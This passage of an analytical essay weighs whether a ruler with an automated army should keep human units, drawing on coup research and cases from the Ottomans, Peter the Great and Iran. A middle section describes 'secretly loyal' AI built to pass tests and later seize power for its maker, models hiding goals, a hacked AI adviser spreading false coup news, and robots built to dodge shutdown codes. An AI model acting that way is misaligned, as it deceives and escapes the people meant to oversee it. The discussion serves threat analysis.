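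### Safer ways to insure against a failure

The ruler could instead spend the brigade's budget on a substitute. Each substitute lowers f or s, so the unit has less to save him from. The table starts from the first example (f = 0.02, s = 0.5) and changes it one step at a time. All the figures are invented.

| What the ruler adds | What changes | Risk without the unit | Risk with the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
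| Nothing | – | 1.00% | 0.66% |
| Second fleet that fails with the first half the time | f = 0.01 | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| Second fleet that fails with the first one time in ten | f = 0.002 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| Faster repair | s = 0.1 | 0.20% | 0.53% |
| Foreign troops | s = 0.25 | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| Foreign troops who also deter the unit | s = 0.25, d = 0.1 | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| Emergency recruits | s = 0.45 | 0.90% | 0.64% |

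**A second fleet of machines.** The ruler in the example disbands the brigade if a second supplier's machines fail along with the first fleet less than about 23% of the time. (This ignores the chance that whoever runs the second fleet turns it against him.)

Engineers have tried something similar with software for decades, by having separate teams write the same program, hoping they would make different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied 27 versions of a program, written independently at two universities. Individually, the versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Minor differences in how the teams worked seemed unlikely to help much. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out that AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. Those versions may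 still share the flaws of the model that wrote them. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Using a different developer's model gives only limited protection against shared failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make both wrong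 by the same amount. None of this work measures how often armed machines stop at the same time, but it makes it reckless to assume that two suppliers' machines would fail independently.

**Faster repair.** In July 2025 a software fault at Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's drone units rely on, caused a common-mode failure that cut communications along the front for about two and a half hours, according to Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*. The commander of the drone forces wrote that his units kept flying combat missions without a video feed, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). UNN's *Commander of the SBS "Madyar" reported on the suspension of Starlink's operation* describes another outage along the entire front, after which service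 also recovered gradually.

If such outages count as failures, f is far above 2%. But s is tiny, because hardly anyone can overthrow a government in two and a half hours at night while some of its weapons still work. The ruler should therefore count only failures long enough for somebody to exploit. Faster repair makes those rarer, which in the table makes the unit a clear liability. It should also make the brigade less willing to attempt a coup, but even if d fell from 0.2 to 0.04, the risk with the unit would be 0.22%, still slightly above the 0.20% without it. Repair crews also can't seize the palace, though their engineers may be able to keep the machines switched off.

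In two recent cases, foreign forces helped save a government within about a day. In Benin in December 2025, the Republican Guard fought plotters at the president's residence, and Nigeria carried out strikes and sent troops the same day, according to Vanguard's *Benin hunts soldiers behind failed coup* (2025). In the Niger mutiny, the rebels outnumbered the presidential guard and held an air base for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps intervened on the ground and from the air. The corps has only 200 to 300 people in the country, according to ABC News. A diplomatic source quoted in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026) said the guard retook the base "with the help of the Russians".

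In both countries the foreign troops joined a local unit that was already fighting for the ruler, so the cases are poor evidence that foreign troops could replace such a unit. They may even be a reason to keep one. The ruler in the example should disband his brigade if foreign troops only reduce the outside threat, but he should keep it if their presence also halves the chance that the brigade turns on him.

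Foreign help may also fail to arrive. The West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene after Niger's 2023 coup but did not. An ally that has automated its own army with machines from the same supplier might have no working forces to send.

Instead of keeping a fallback unit, the ruler could wait for the automated forces to fail and then hand out rifles to his supporters. After reports of a foiled coup in Burkina Faso in January 2026, hundreds of the ruler's supporters occupied roundabouts in the capital overnight to form a barrier against any takeover, according to News Ghana's *Burkina Faso Reports Foiled Coup Attempt Linked to Former Leader* (2026). Nobody had independently confirmed the plot, so the episode shows only that supporters can gather quickly, not that they could stop soldiers. Such recruits would pose no coup risk in ordinary years because the force would not yet exist,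 but in a three-day stoppage they would learn little beyond how to block a road. They would be more useful in a stoppage that lasted a month, but by then the ruler's plan for quick repairs would have failed.

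## What rulers did with old guards once they had more loyal troops

To disband his brigade, the ruler would have to send 3,000 armed people home, and they might refuse. The formula above omits this danger because it only drops the brigade from the sum, and his yearly risk does not include the months before the dissolution, when the danger is concentrated. Rulers faced the same problem long before automated forces existed, whenever they acquired troops they trusted more than the ones they already had.

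### Purging officers while they are weak

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge officers when they least fear a coup, because officers can usually see a purge happening and can stage a coup while they still have the means. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

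Sudduth's model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how hard to purge and the officers decide whether to stage a coup at once. If they wait, the purge takes effect, and the ruler then offers them just enough of the country's resources to keep them from rebelling. Write p₁ for a coup's chance of success now, p₂ for its later chance if there is no purge, and e for the effort the ruler puts into purging. The purge cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + e), and the officers wait as long as:

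p₂/(1 + e) ≥ p₁

The largest purge the officers will tolerate is therefore e = p₂/p₁ − 1. If a coup would succeed 10% of the time now (p₁) and 40% later (p₂), the ruler can set e at 3 and bring the later chance down to 10%. This makes the officers' temporary weakness permanent, but any harsher purge would provoke a coup. If p₁ is at least as high as p₂, the officers will not tolerate any purge.

To test this, Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years (one leader observed for one year). Sudduth counted a dismissal as a purge only if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, had criticised the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. Nobody can observe how officers rated their chances, so the main test uses rulers who took power in a coup. A successful coup shows everyone that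 enough armed people back the new ruler, which should discourage another attempt for a while. These rulers did face a lower risk of being overthrown in their first two years or so, and they purged more than other rulers for about five years. Sudduth's estimates imply that their odds of purging in the first year were about three times those of other rulers. Rulers who came to power in other ways were in most danger at the start, when they purged least.

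A ruler who took power by force may have more people to get rid of. Sudduth left out officers who had fought the ruler during the coup, and the result also held without those tied to the previous government. In a second test, rulers purged more when their estimated risk of being overthrown was lower than usual for their country. The estimate comes from a statistical model based on factors such as national income and military budgets, so it is only a rough guide to what officers believed.

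A working machine army would certainly lower p₁, the brigade's present chance of success. But Sudduth's officers tolerate a purge because they expect to recover, and a brigade facing machines that will only get better can't expect that. Unreliable machines help the ruler here, because a commander who expects them to stop working at some point, giving him a much better chance, has a reason to keep quiet while the ruler takes away some of his ammunition.

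An officer has no such reason to wait if the ruler dissolves the whole brigade, because he won't get a later chance. In Sudduth's model, officers with any chance of success would then rebel, since failure would leave them no worse off, but real officers risk prison or death. The commander in McMahon and Slantchev's example, who loses 0.30 by attempting a coup, would accept dissolution if his chance of taking and keeping power were below 30%, even if dissolution left him with nothing. A complete machine army could reduce his chance to well below that.

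### The danger during replacement

The machines will arrive over time, however. Suppose a coup by the brigade would have a 50% chance of success before the first delivery, 35% when half the machines are in place and 5% when all of them are. Officers who know the delivery schedule will see that they must act before the second half arrives. The ruler would like to promise that they will keep their pay and barracks, but they have little reason to believe it, because after the last delivery he will have the power and the motive to break that promise. This is called a *commitment problem*.

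Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, work out what it costs to buy off soldiers in this position. They consider a new democracy that inherits a large army from a rich elite, which had used it to repress everybody else. The voters have no use for such an army and will disband it as soon as they can, which in the basic model takes one period. The soldiers know this, so only money paid now can stop them from seizing power. Let w be a soldier's income under military rule, a the income of a discharged soldier, q a coup's chance of success, and β (between 0 and 1) the weight that soldiers give to the next period relative to this one. The lowest pay that prevents a coup is:

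β/(1 − β) × q × (w − a)

This can be a large sum because a coup would bring soldiers the extra income in every later period, while the government can compensate them only once. Suppose β is 0.9, a is 1 and w is 4. If a coup has a 14% chance of success, the government must pay each soldier 3.78 to prevent it. Taxes can raise at most 4 per soldier, so the government cannot afford to prevent a coup with a chance of success above about 15%. Both sides would be better off if the government could make a believable promise of future pay.

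In the same example, the elite that still needed its soldiers for repression could have kept them loyal by paying only 1.28 per period. A dictator who automates his army moves from the elite's position to the new democracy's, because his soldiers can see that he will soon have no use for them. Acemoglu and colleagues do not model a dictator who replaces his own army, so this is an analogy. It may be too gloomy, because the machines already in place reduce q, which makes the remaining soldiers cheaper to buy off.

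A foreign enemy makes the government's promises easier to believe, because the government still needs the army. If the enemy has a 10% chance of disappearing each period, the highest q at which the government can afford to prevent a coup rises from 15% to 28%. Expected machine failures might do the same for a fallback unit. A ruler's promise to keep the brigade is more believable if his stated reason is that the machines sometimes break down than if it is gratitude.

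A ruler may face a coup even if he means to keep his old guard brigade. Soldiers in autocracies know little about a ruler's plans, and *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) cites work by Milan Svolik in which soldiers rebel because they wrongly think the ruler is breaking his promises. A ruler who buys armed robots only for the border will struggle to prove that they will never replace the brigade. Statistical studies also find that creating a new armed force tends to provoke coup attempts.

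### Two sultans and the Janissaries

Two Ottoman sultans tried to replace the Janissaries, with opposite results. The corps began in the 14th century as the sultan's household infantry. By the 18th century it was large, its members had trades, families and allies in the capital, and it had removed several sultans. Janissaries killed Osman II in 1622, amid rumours that he planned to replace them.

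Selim III began building a separate army, the New Order, in the early 1790s, near the end of a lost war with Russia. It had Western drill and its own treasury, and by 1806 it had grown to about 23,000 men. He kept the Janissaries as well. In the summer of 1806 he tried to set up New Order barracks in the Balkans, but local magnates and Janissary garrisons forced his troops back. The following May, auxiliary soldiers in the forts along the Bosphorus mutinied over plans to put them in New Order uniforms, and the Janissaries joined them. Selim kept his new troops in their barracks and agreed to disband them. The rebels deposed him anyway, and his successor had him killed a year later.

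Selim might have won if he had let the new army fight. A ruler who hesitates to fire on his own soldiers gets little protection from having a stronger force, whether it is made up of machines or of men like the New Order's. The empire was also at war with Russia, which, by Acemoglu and colleagues' argument, should have reassured the Janissaries that the sultan needed them. Perhaps it did not because Selim had built the New Order to fight foreign armies too, and a foreign enemy protects old soldiers only while the ruler has no one else to fight it.

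Mahmud II came to the throne in July 1808, when a provincial magnate, Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, marched his own troops into the capital and deposed Selim's successor. On Sudduth's theory this was a good moment to act against the Janissaries, and Mustafa Pasha, now grand vizier, quickly began raising another corps. But most of the troops he had brought with him soon left the city. In November the Janissaries revolted, and Mustafa Pasha died in the fighting. Mahmud gave up the new corps. He kept his throne partly because he had ordered the death of his half-brother, which left the rebels no other prince to put in his place.

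Mahmud then waited almost 18 years. He promoted Janissary officers who would cooperate, got rid of others and built up the artillery. In May 1826 he announced a new drilled unit, this time recruited from the Janissaries. They revolted in June, and his gunners shelled their barracks. Thousands died in the fighting and the executions that followed. Mahmud abolished the corps and only then began to build a full replacement. Selim, by contrast, had built his new army while the Janissaries could still fight back.

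Russia declared war in April 1828, when Mahmud's new army was less than two years old. By August 1829 Russian troops had taken Edirne, about 240 km from the capital, and the next month he signed a peace treaty on harsh terms. Keeping the Janissaries might at most have made the defeat less severe, since the empire had lost its three previous wars with Russia while it still had them. Mahmud stayed on the throne until he died in 1839.

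### Peter the Great and the Streltsy

The Streltsy were musketeers who had guarded Moscow since the 16th century. In 1682, when Peter the Great was nine, they stormed the Kremlin and killed several of his relatives, and his half-sister Sophia became regent. As he grew up, he turned the companies he had used for war games into two guards regiments. He also had other infantry trained in Western drill, some under foreign officers.

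In June 1698, while Peter was travelling in western Europe, four regiments of Streltsy posted far from their families marched on Moscow. Government troops with better artillery defeated them in a short battle outside the city. Peter hurried home, had more than a thousand of them executed and began breaking up the Moscow regiments.

His timing fits a pattern in Sudduth's data, where the odds of a purge were about twice as high for rulers who had survived a failed coup as for those who had not. Like a successful coup, a failed one shows which side is stronger. Mahmud, too, acted straight after defeating a revolt, although he had spent years preparing to abolish the Janissaries.

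Peter did not disband all of the Streltsy. Some units served in the war with Sweden, and others remained in provincial towns for years. Some accounts say he stopped disbanding them because Sweden beat his army, much of it newly recruited, at Narva in November 1700. Narva may not have been the reason, though. Peter had gone to war in August and already needed trained men. He had also begun with the Moscow regiments, which were the most dangerous to him, and might have been slow to dissolve distant garrisons even if he had won the battle. Keeping those garrisons was risky, since Streltsy in Astrakhan took part in a revolt in 1705.

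It is safe to conclude only that Peter removed the old guard from around the palace and kept using part of it elsewhere. A ruler with many human units could do the same, but not one whose only brigade must stay close enough to reach the palace during a three-day stoppage.

### Iran's two armies

Iran's revolutionaries took over an army whose commanders had let the Shah's last government collapse by declaring the army neutral in February 1979. The army had behaved like the competent armies in Paine's model, which stand aside because they expect to outlast the regime.

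Iran's new rulers did not trust the old army. In May 1979 they founded a second force, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, to protect the revolution. CursDeGuvernare's *Ce armată are Iranul. Artesh versus Gărzile Revoluționare*, a Romanian article comparing the two forces, says the Guard's mandate is usually read as including foiling coups by the regular army. The government also purged about 12,000 people from the old army, by the usual estimate. In July 1980 it uncovered a coup plot centred on the air force, and jailed or executed many of those involved.

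Iraq invaded that September. The Guards were mostly lightly armed infantry and could not fly the Shah's American jets, so the government still needed pilots it had just imprisoned, and it released them to fly. Iraq took the port of Khorramshahr in October, and Iran did not win it back until May 1982. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the purge, since the revolution had also cut Iran off from American spare parts.

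The regular army has survived beside the Guards ever since. A new war began in late February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba now commands both forces. Al Jazeera's *حارسا "التراب" و"الثورة".. لماذا تدير إيران الحرب بجيشين؟*, on why Iran fights with two armies, puts the regular army at about 400,000 and the Guards at about 190,000, though other estimates for the army are nearer 350,000. The Guards are smaller but have better weapons, including the ballistic missiles and attack drones, which they run. Their volunteer militia, the Basij, handles internal security. Many of the air force's roughly 250 combat aircraft date from before the revolution, according to Mondo's *Kolika je prava vojna moć Irana*.

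Al Jazeera suggests that Iran keeps two armies to prevent either from holding all the military power and to help the regime survive a crippling blow to one of them. The second purpose resembles that of a fallback unit, and recent wars have tested it a little. The Guards lost their commander in June 2025 and his successor in 2026, yet the regular army remained under the new leader's command. McMahon and Slantchev would expect this because a powerful enemy was attacking. But the Guards remained an organised force, so the army never had the capital to itself, whereas the brigade would during a stoppage.

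Mojtaba Khamenei has since moved further towards the Guards. Sleiman (2026) writes in *The Militant Republic of Iran* that his military appointments in early August empowered a new group of hardliners. Khamenei made Ali Abdollahi, a Guards officer, chief of the general staff and gave the deputy's post to Kiyumars Heydari, a former commander of the regular army's ground forces, according to Anadolu Agency's *İran'da komuta kademesine yapılan atamalar ülkenin askeri yapısını yeniden gündeme getirdi*. Abdollahi's predecessor, who died in the war, came from the regular army, so the army has lost the top post. The army's spokesman said in August that the armed forces remained ready despite two recent wars, according to PressTV's *Iran Army in full readiness, constantly enhancing combat capabilities* (2026), but Iranian state media would probably report this whatever the army's condition.

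### Why some old forces survived

Four cases can't show how often rulers succeed in replacing an old guard, especially since two involve the same corps and all four were chosen for their differences. They are also famous, and a ruler who quietly pensioned off his old guard would be easier to overlook. The cases can still help identify what influenced a ruler's choice.

| Ruler | Foreign threat | New force | Could the old force resist? | What happened to it |
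|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim III, 1807 | At war with Russia | About 23,000 men, kept in barracks | Yes | It survived and deposed him |
| Mahmud II, 1826 | Greek revolt, but no war with Russia | Loyal artillery, full replacement not yet built | It tried and lost | He destroyed it |
| Peter, 1698–1700 | War with Sweden from August 1700 | Guards regiments and many recruits | Not after its defeat in 1698 | He broke up part and used part |
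| Iran, 1979–80 | Iraqi invasion | Light infantry, no pilots | Little, after the purge | The government kept it, much weakened |

The old force's ability to resist mattered most. Selim could not realistically disband the Janissaries because he was not willing to fight them. The other three rulers could do largely as they liked with their old forces, at least for a time.

Foreign war helps to explain why Peter and the Iranians kept some of their old soldiers while Mahmud, who had no such war in 1826, kept none. But war does not reliably protect old soldiers. In Sudduth's data, rulers fighting another country had nearly twice the odds of purging officers, perhaps because war gave them an excuse. The link is weaker when officers tied to an earlier government are excluded. Dismissing officers is also a much smaller step than disbanding an army, and a ruler with a foreign enemy may settle for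 it because he still needs the army.

Removing the old force weakened a ruler more if it took longer to replace. Mahmud had to train an army almost from nothing, and Russia attacked before he had finished. Iran could get pilots back quickly because they were alive, nearby and still knew how to fly. A ruler who disbanded his brigade might be able to recall its soldiers for a few years, until they grew old or forgot their training. But Iran's pilots returned to fight a foreign invader. Soldiers would have less reason to return if the ruler who had sacked them wanted protection from a crowd of their neighbours.

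Once a machine army was complete, neither resistance nor foreign war would protect the brigade. The ruler's only reason to keep it would be that the machines might fail. None of the rulers above had this reason in the same form, because every new force they built was human.

Human troops also made replacement slower and less certain. Selim spent more than a decade building his new army in full view of the Janissaries. Mahmud could not be sure that his gunners would fire until they did. A ruler might avoid both problems by openly buying machines for the border and later giving them new orders in a software update. His old guard might then not learn that it had been replaced until it was too late to resist.

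## Human units as a counterweight to those who control the machines

A ruler who has got rid of his old guard no longer has to worry about its officers, but he does have to worry about anyone else who can give his machines orders. That would be a separate reason to keep a human brigade, even if the machines never broke down. The brigade would then have to be a counterweight as well as a reserve. It would need enough strength to fight working machines that obey the wrong person, and its soldiers would need a reason to try.

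The political scientist Erica De Bruin adds two conditions in Hamilton College's *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, an interview about her book of the same name. A counterweight reports to the regime outside the military chain of command, and it has access to the places plotters would need to seize. The brigade in the opening example has its barracks outside the capital, so it lacks that access. If it also takes orders from the ministry that runs the machines, it meets neither condition.

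### How counterweights affect coups

De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail but does not make soldiers less likely to attempt them. She combined data on many countries' security forces over time with sixteen case studies. For the book that grew out of the article, she used more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs, which show who supervised, staffed and equipped each security force in 110 countries over fifty years. This detail matters because a country can have several armed forces but no counterweight if they all answer to the same general. De Bruin (2021) adds in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies could not show that counterbalancing kept rulers in power, because they looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, while her own data include rulers who fell.

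The strength of the regular army could also have biased De Bruin's results if it affected both whether rulers counterbalanced and whether coups succeeded. But she found it only weakly linked to either, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

A counterweight could defeat a coup in two ways. Commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may struggle to recruit them all. Members of the counterweight may also fight because they expect to lose their position if the coup succeeds. The new ruler has good reason to disband a force that his predecessor could still call on. De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, and found that this fear mattered much more than the plotters' difficulty in coordinating. In one of her cases, Kenyan air force men seized the radio station in August 1982 and announced that they had overthrown Daniel arap Moi,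 but loyal army units and a paramilitary police force defeated them.

A coup attempt is more likely, however, in the year after a ruler creates a new security force. De Bruin attributes this to regular soldiers' resentment of the new force. But rulers may also create new forces because they already expect a coup, and according to The Strategy Bridge, she concedes that her evidence cannot rule this out. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators divide their forces despite the risk that the army will retaliate, and treats timing as essential. Sudduth's work on purges also suggests that timing matters.

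A counterweight may still be worth having in that first year. At the historical rate, a ruler has a 2% yearly risk of losing power to a coup. Suppose, using invented changes, that a counterweight cuts an attempt's chance of success from 50% to 30%, and that creating it raises the chance of an attempt from 4% to 6% for one year. The ruler's risk is then 1.8% in the first year and 1.2% a year afterwards. If the army knows the new force is coming but the force can't yet fight, the first-year risk is 3%.

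De Bruin's book also compares four rulers who created counterweights. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard and Modibo Keita of Mali a popular militia, and soldiers overthrew both men. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone created paramilitary police and stayed in power. These cases suggest that armies object to some rivals more than others, but her statistics only partly support this. According to The Strategy Bridge, she finds that new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. Nkrumah's overthrow after he built up a presidential guard doesn't fit that pattern. Cuba is also not a very fair test, because Castro's army had grown out of his own guerrilla force and had less reason to resent him.

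Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, give more reason to doubt that counterweights deter coups. They tested 66 proposed causes of coups on monthly data for 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, running more than three million regressions with different combinations of these factors. They counted a factor as robust if, across all the regressions that tested it, at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effect lay on one side of zero. Slow economic growth, government crises and purges met this standard, but coup-proofing, which they measured by the effective number of separate military organisations, did not.

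The test is severe, and Gassebner and colleagues warn that a factor that fails it may still matter. They also studied only whether anyone attempted a coup, and their result on attempts agrees with De Bruin's. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann says his own research left him "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would like to know how her results on the success of coups change with other measures of counterbalancing. This matters to a ruler because a lower chance that a coup succeeds is the only benefit De Bruin finds.

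### When the machines are the new force

At first, the machines are a counterweight to the human army. A ruler who buys a few hundred armed robots and puts them under his own office has created a new security force. If they are like the human forces in De Bruin's data, the risk of a coup attempt will be higher in the following year. The army may resent the robots more than it would a presidential guard, because they could take all of its jobs and not just some of its money and prestige. Selim III lost his throne over a new army, even though that army employed human soldiers.

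Machines might also deter plotters better than human counterweights do. Plotters can hope that a presidential guard will wait to see who is winning, because its members have their own futures to think about. They could not expect this of palace robots that were widely known to fire on any armed group without the right code. But plotters would then have less need to win over soldiers, and would look for the person who had the code.

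### Who could turn the machines on the ruler

Once machines do most of the work, a commander can order them to the palace without persuading any subordinates. The technicians who send out software updates can change overnight what thousands of machines do, and a hacker may be able to do the same from abroad. Forethought is especially worried about small groups with exclusive access to the best AI that might find many vulnerabilities in many kinds of system at once.

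The company that supplies the AI may be the hardest to guard against. Forethought calls an AI system *secretly loyal* if it appears to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for someone else. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model. That model would build the same loyalty into its successors. Eventually the army would buy robots that ran on one of these successors, and the robots would pass the army's tests and behave properly until he ordered them to seize power.

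In early 2025, Forethought judged that building a hidden loyalty into a prominent AI system would take a great deal of work and that someone would probably notice. But researchers had already built demonstration models that hid their goals until they could act on them. Detection methods will improve, but if one company is far ahead of the rest, it may be the only organisation with enough expertise to vet its own products.

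A ruler who became suspicious of a supplier might find it hard to replace. *Algorithmic A-Legality* cites a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American software company, that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". A government could not remove a company in that position within a week.

The strongest reason for a ruler to keep human units is that they are a counterweight to the people who control the machines. He may never be sure that 3,000 soldiers are loyal, but nobody can change all their loyalties overnight with a software update. A plotter has to win over their officers one at a time, and any of them might report him.

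### Whether a brigade could stop a working machine army

The brigade would probably lose a direct fight. If its chance of winning again equals its share of the total strength, a brigade of strength 4 has a 17% chance of beating machines of strength 20 and a 4% chance of beating machines of strength 100.

Under the same assumption, adding the brigade lowers the ruler's risk only if it is less likely to turn on him than the people who control the machines. If each force has a yearly chance of turning, and those that turn fight together against the rest, his yearly risk is the average of these chances, weighted by each force's strength. If his only force is a fleet of machines whose controllers have a 1% chance of turning, his risk is 1%. Adding a brigade of strength 4 that would never turn on him lowers this only to 0.83%. If the brigade also has a 1% chance of turning, the risk stays at 1%,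 and if it has a 2% chance, the risk rises to 1.17%.

The brigade's soldiers would have some motive to fight, since whoever captured the machines might well get rid of the brigade, and De Bruin's evidence suggests that such fears make counterweights resist. But the forces she studied had a position worth defending. A dormant brigade on low pay, whose officers suspect that the ruler himself will dissolve it, might see little difference between him and the plotters. To be confident of its help, the ruler would have to spend money on treating it well.

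Resistance might also make matters much worse for everyone else. The Strategy Bridge reports that armed counterweights raise the risk that a coup attempt escalates into civil war. De Bruin contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that led to civil war. A brigade fighting captured machines with little chance of winning could turn a quick seizure of power into weeks of fighting in the capital. The city's residents would probably not want that, even if the ruler preferred it to certain defeat.

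### Whether a second fleet would do better

A second fleet of machines, with its own manufacturer and commander, would be much stronger than a brigade, and the ruler might already want one in case the first breaks down. But it may do less as a counterweight than he expects. By the rule above, if two equally strong fleets each have a 1% chance of turning against him, his risk is still exactly 1%, even if the fleets have no weaknesses in common. A plotter who captures one fleet wins only half the time, but there are twice as many fleets to capture.

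The result depends heavily on how machines fight each other. If whichever fleet struck first always won, adding a second fleet would double the ruler's risk from 1% to about 2%. If the larger side always won, having three equal fleets would cut the risk to about 0.03%, provided that each fleet's chance of turning on him did not depend on what the others did. If the three shared a flaw that turned them all at once, his risk would stay at 1%. Armies of machines have never fought each other, so there is no record from which to judge which assumption is closest.

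The calculation also leaves out deterrence. A plotter who would attack if he were sure to win might not attack with only an even chance of winning. Among human forces, however, counterweights did not reduce coup attempts. De Bruin blames this partly on soldiers' resentment of rival forces, and machines presumably wouldn't resent one another.

A second automated fleet would also lack the motive that makes human counterweights resist a coup. A soldier fights a coup because he expects to lose his job or worse if it succeeds. A machine built to defend the ruler needs no such reason, and one secretly loyal to somebody else won't change sides if the ruler offers it a better future. The fleet's commander, its technicians and the company that hopes to keep the contract could still share the soldier's motive, but there may be only a few dozen of these people, which makes them easier to bribe or threaten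 than a brigade.

A second fleet mainly creates a barrier to coordination, because a plotter has to steal two sets of codes or break into two different systems. De Bruin found that such barriers did little to defeat coups by human soldiers, but they might work better with machines. A colonel can talk an old friend in the presidential guard into joining a plot, but he can't persuade a fleet that accepts only signed orders. The barrier disappears if both fleets run on AI derived from the same compromised model.

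### Guarding data centres, command posts and off-switches

A small human unit could matter more if it held something the machines depend on. Nobody has tried this against a machine army, so the argument rests on how such an army would have to work. Suppose every software update goes out from one building, and the machines reject any update that lacks a code from a device kept there. Fifty armed guards who answer directly to the ruler could stop a disloyal colonel from entering and sending a new program. They would also satisfy both of De Bruin's conditions, because they would be outside the army's chain of command and already at the place plotters needed to seize.

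Guards would do less against a remote hacker, and they could not detect a loyalty that the manufacturer had hidden in the machines years earlier. Forethought's main remedy for hidden loyalties is an audit by outsiders with access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code that produced it. For disloyal commanders, it suggests sending orders through several officials or requiring more than one senior official to approve them. Guards could protect those officials from a plotter trying to force their approval at gunpoint. But a ruler may dislike sharing control this way, because Forethought intends it to stop any one person, including him, from controlling enough machines for a coup.

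If the machines have already turned, the guards could try to switch them off. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop only the machines that depend on it, and robots that carry their own software would keep going. Designers could make each robot shut down unless it received a new code every day, but a manufacturer who had built a secret loyalty into the robots would probably also have built in a way for them to keep running without the code.

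A shortage of ammunition or power is harder to overcome by reprogramming the machines. If people still had to reload them every couple of days, as with the armed robot in Ukraine, a human unit that held the depots and charging stations could stop captured machines within days. This would work only if the ruler had not automated the depots too, and if the unit could hold out against the machines until their ammunition or power ran out.

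Guards also need to know that something is wrong. Coups often succeed because they seem certain to succeed, so nobody resists. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already over. Guards who relied on the same adviser might let the officers in. They would need an independent way to reach the ruler, and a standing order to shut the machines down if they couldn't reach him or her.

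That standing order is itself dangerous to the ruler. A brigade in barracks has little chance of taking the palace until the machines stop, but guards with an off-switch can stop them on a day the brigade chooses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attempt to take over the machines that would succeed without the guards, and the guards would stop 30% of such attempts. The guards then lower the ruler's yearly risk by 0.6 percentage points, so he is better off with them only if the yearly chance that they help the brigade overthrow him is below 0.6%.

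## Keeping a human unit while limiting what it can do

Guards who hold an off-switch can do a ruler so much harm that he might prefer soldiers who can do less. Many rulers who distrusted their armies kept them but made it harder for the soldiers to move quickly, act together or fight for long.

### How each restriction blocks a coup

Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power in November 1970, and nobody overthrew him. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes five measures that Assad's regime shared with those of Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The regimes gave critical posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler, built a second army beside the regular one, had several security agencies watch the soldiers and each other, improved officers' technical skills, and funded these measures.

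The simplest restriction is to station the unit far from the capital. After a survey in 1974, Saudi Arabia moved its regular army to new military cities near the borders. It stationed much of the National Guard, a separate force recruited from loyal tribes, between the army and the capital. Army plotters would have to drive a long way past armed men, which would give others plenty of time to notice them. The Saudis also limited the fuel for their air force's training flights so that the planes could not go far. Withholding ammunition has a similar effect, since a brigade with ten rounds a man would struggle to complete a coup.

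A ruler can also keep officers from joining forces against him. In Iraq, the Republican Guard, an elite force, and the Popular Army, a party militia, reported directly to Saddam Hussein instead of the defence ministry, so no general could give orders to all of Iraq's troops. According to Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, Saddam moved officers often, before their soldiers could become loyal to them. Political officers in each unit reported to him, so a commander could hardly discuss a plot without risking being overheard.

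Recruiting from the ruler's own family or minority affects what soldiers want but doesn't reduce their strength. Quinlivan calculates that, with Iraq's age structure, a division of 10,000 needs a community of more than 70,000, even if every man between 20 and 39 joins. By the same arithmetic, a brigade of 3,000 needs a community of about 22,000, roughly the size of Saddam's own tribe. A ruler whose machines did most military work could recruit all his human soldiers from one clan, which no ruler with a large army could do.

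Such soldiers have more to fear from a new regime, and in Paine's model that makes them less likely to stand aside. But a relative may also think he has a claim to rule. When Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades in Damascus, meant to succeed him. Rifaat's troops and units loyal to the president confronted each other for about a month before Rifaat backed down.

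Foreign soldiers usually have no such claim, and few friends in the crowd. Louis XVI's Swiss Guards fought for the Tuileries palace in August 1792, when many French troops had joined the other side, and most of the Swiss died. But foreign soldiers can still stage a coup. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom Egypt's sultans had bought abroad, killed the sultan and then ruled the country for more than 250 years.

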